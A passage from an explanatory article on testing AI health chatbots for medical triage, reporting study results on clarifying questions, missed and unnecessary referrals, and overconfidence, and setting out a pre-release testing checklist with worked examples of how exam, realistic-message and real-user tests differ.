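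They tested 11 models on 123 of the cases. When the right step was to ask, only 19.0% of replies did so. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, this rose to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment too soon.

Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. GPT-5.5 gave each reply a single label, so a reply that recommended a doctor and then asked a question could count only as a recommendation. A length limit may also have cut off questions at the end of some replies. But users may miss questions at the end too. When someone typed only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT gave home remedies, then a long list of emergency signs, and then its questions, which a dizzy person might not reach.

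On the public part of the test, models without the instruction chose the right step 59% of the time once all the facts were available, compared with 47% across all stages. They got every stage right in only 22% of cases. A test that uses only complete descriptions would miss the early mistakes, and someone who follows early advice may never send the later facts.

The patients in these cases were unusually forthcoming. They gave the next facts whatever the model had said, so the test can't show whether a good question would have drawn out those facts or whether a reassuring answer would have ended the conversation.

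### Three kinds of test

The ChatGPT Health study resembled an exam, while Draelos and colleagues sent realistic messages and scored the replies. The patient-style replication also scored replies to realistic messages, so it doesn't show how patients act on the answers. A team has to watch real people use the assistant to learn that.

| Kind of test | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
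| Exam questions | Whether the model knows the answer when it has the facts | Vague wording, questions the model would have asked, and conditional advice |
| Realistic messages sent by researchers | How the model handles everyday wording and missing facts | What people reply, how much they read and what they do |
| Real people in conversation | Whether people make good decisions with the assistant's help | Rare emergencies, and how people behave when they are really ill |

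Suppose an assistant gives the right advice 95% of the time when it knows the decisive fact and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it learns the fact in 80% of conversations, 860 of 1,000 users get the right advice. If 85% of them follow it, and 20% of the users who get wrong advice do the right thing anyway, 759 people make the right decision. The assistant would score 95% on an exam and 86% on realistic messages, but a test with real people would find that only 76% of them made the right decision.

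The team can then compare three improvements, only the first of which an exam would detect. If the assistant's accuracy when given complete facts rose from 95% to 99%, the number of right decisions would increase from 759 to 780. If the assistant asked better questions, so that the decisive fact came out in 95% of conversations, the number would be 803. If clearer advice led 95% of people to follow correct answers, without making them accept more wrong ones, it would be 845.

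### A checklist before release

A team can use the same four steps for any product whose mistakes could do serious harm:

1. **Test the real product with realistic wording.** Show lay people a short video of the situation and ask them to write the first message, because a doctor's summary already contains the right terms. Use the actual app, with its system prompt, default model and safety banners. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, adding an instruction to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently it needs care gave GPT-5.3 Instant the study's highest accuracy, 90%.
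2. **Remove an important fact from each case.** Experts should then decide again what the right response is, because it may have changed. The team should also add distractions. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, a remark from friends or family playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.
3. **Let the assistant ask questions, and answer them.** Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies, which makes the test repeatable. The script can say "I don't know" to anything unexpected. For the tax helper, it would reveal that the person is an employee only if the assistant asked about employment. Another option is to have a language model play the user, as *SIM-UT* (2026) did for three health chatbots on WhatsApp. The team should include some awkward behaviour that real users show, such as repeating misinformation from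 social media or saying they can't follow a diet because their canteen has a fixed menu.
4. **Make the user's final decision the main outcome.** Recruit people without prompting skill, let them talk to the assistant, and ask what they would do next and how soon. Blind marking by experts and a comparison group without the assistant are as useful here as in the earlier test of the tax helper. Recording whether the advice was right also lets the team calculate the measures of reliance described earlier.

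The team should report missed cases and unnecessary referrals separately, because a single accuracy score would hide which mistake an assistant tends to make. With the short instruction in Hua and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%), but recommended unnecessary care in 57% of the cases that didn't yet call for a doctor. Gemini Pro recommended unnecessary care in only 15% of such cases, but failed to recommend a doctor in 64% of the cases that needed one.

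The team should also publish how often the experts who mark the assistant's answers disagree. These experts should review answers the assistant reports high confidence in, as well as those it is unsure about, because in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged.

A team learns more from testing different cases than from repeating the same ones. If an assistant handles four randomly chosen emergencies correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is still 53%, however many times the team repeats those four. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the team needs to test 59 different emergencies without a failure. It should decide before the test how many serious errors would delay the release.

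Test results also go out of date. The main test of ChatGPT Health took three days in January, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the researchers plan to test updated versions. A product team can rerun its scripted cases whenever the model or system prompt changes, and repeat the test with real people when the team changes how the assistant asks questions or presents advice.
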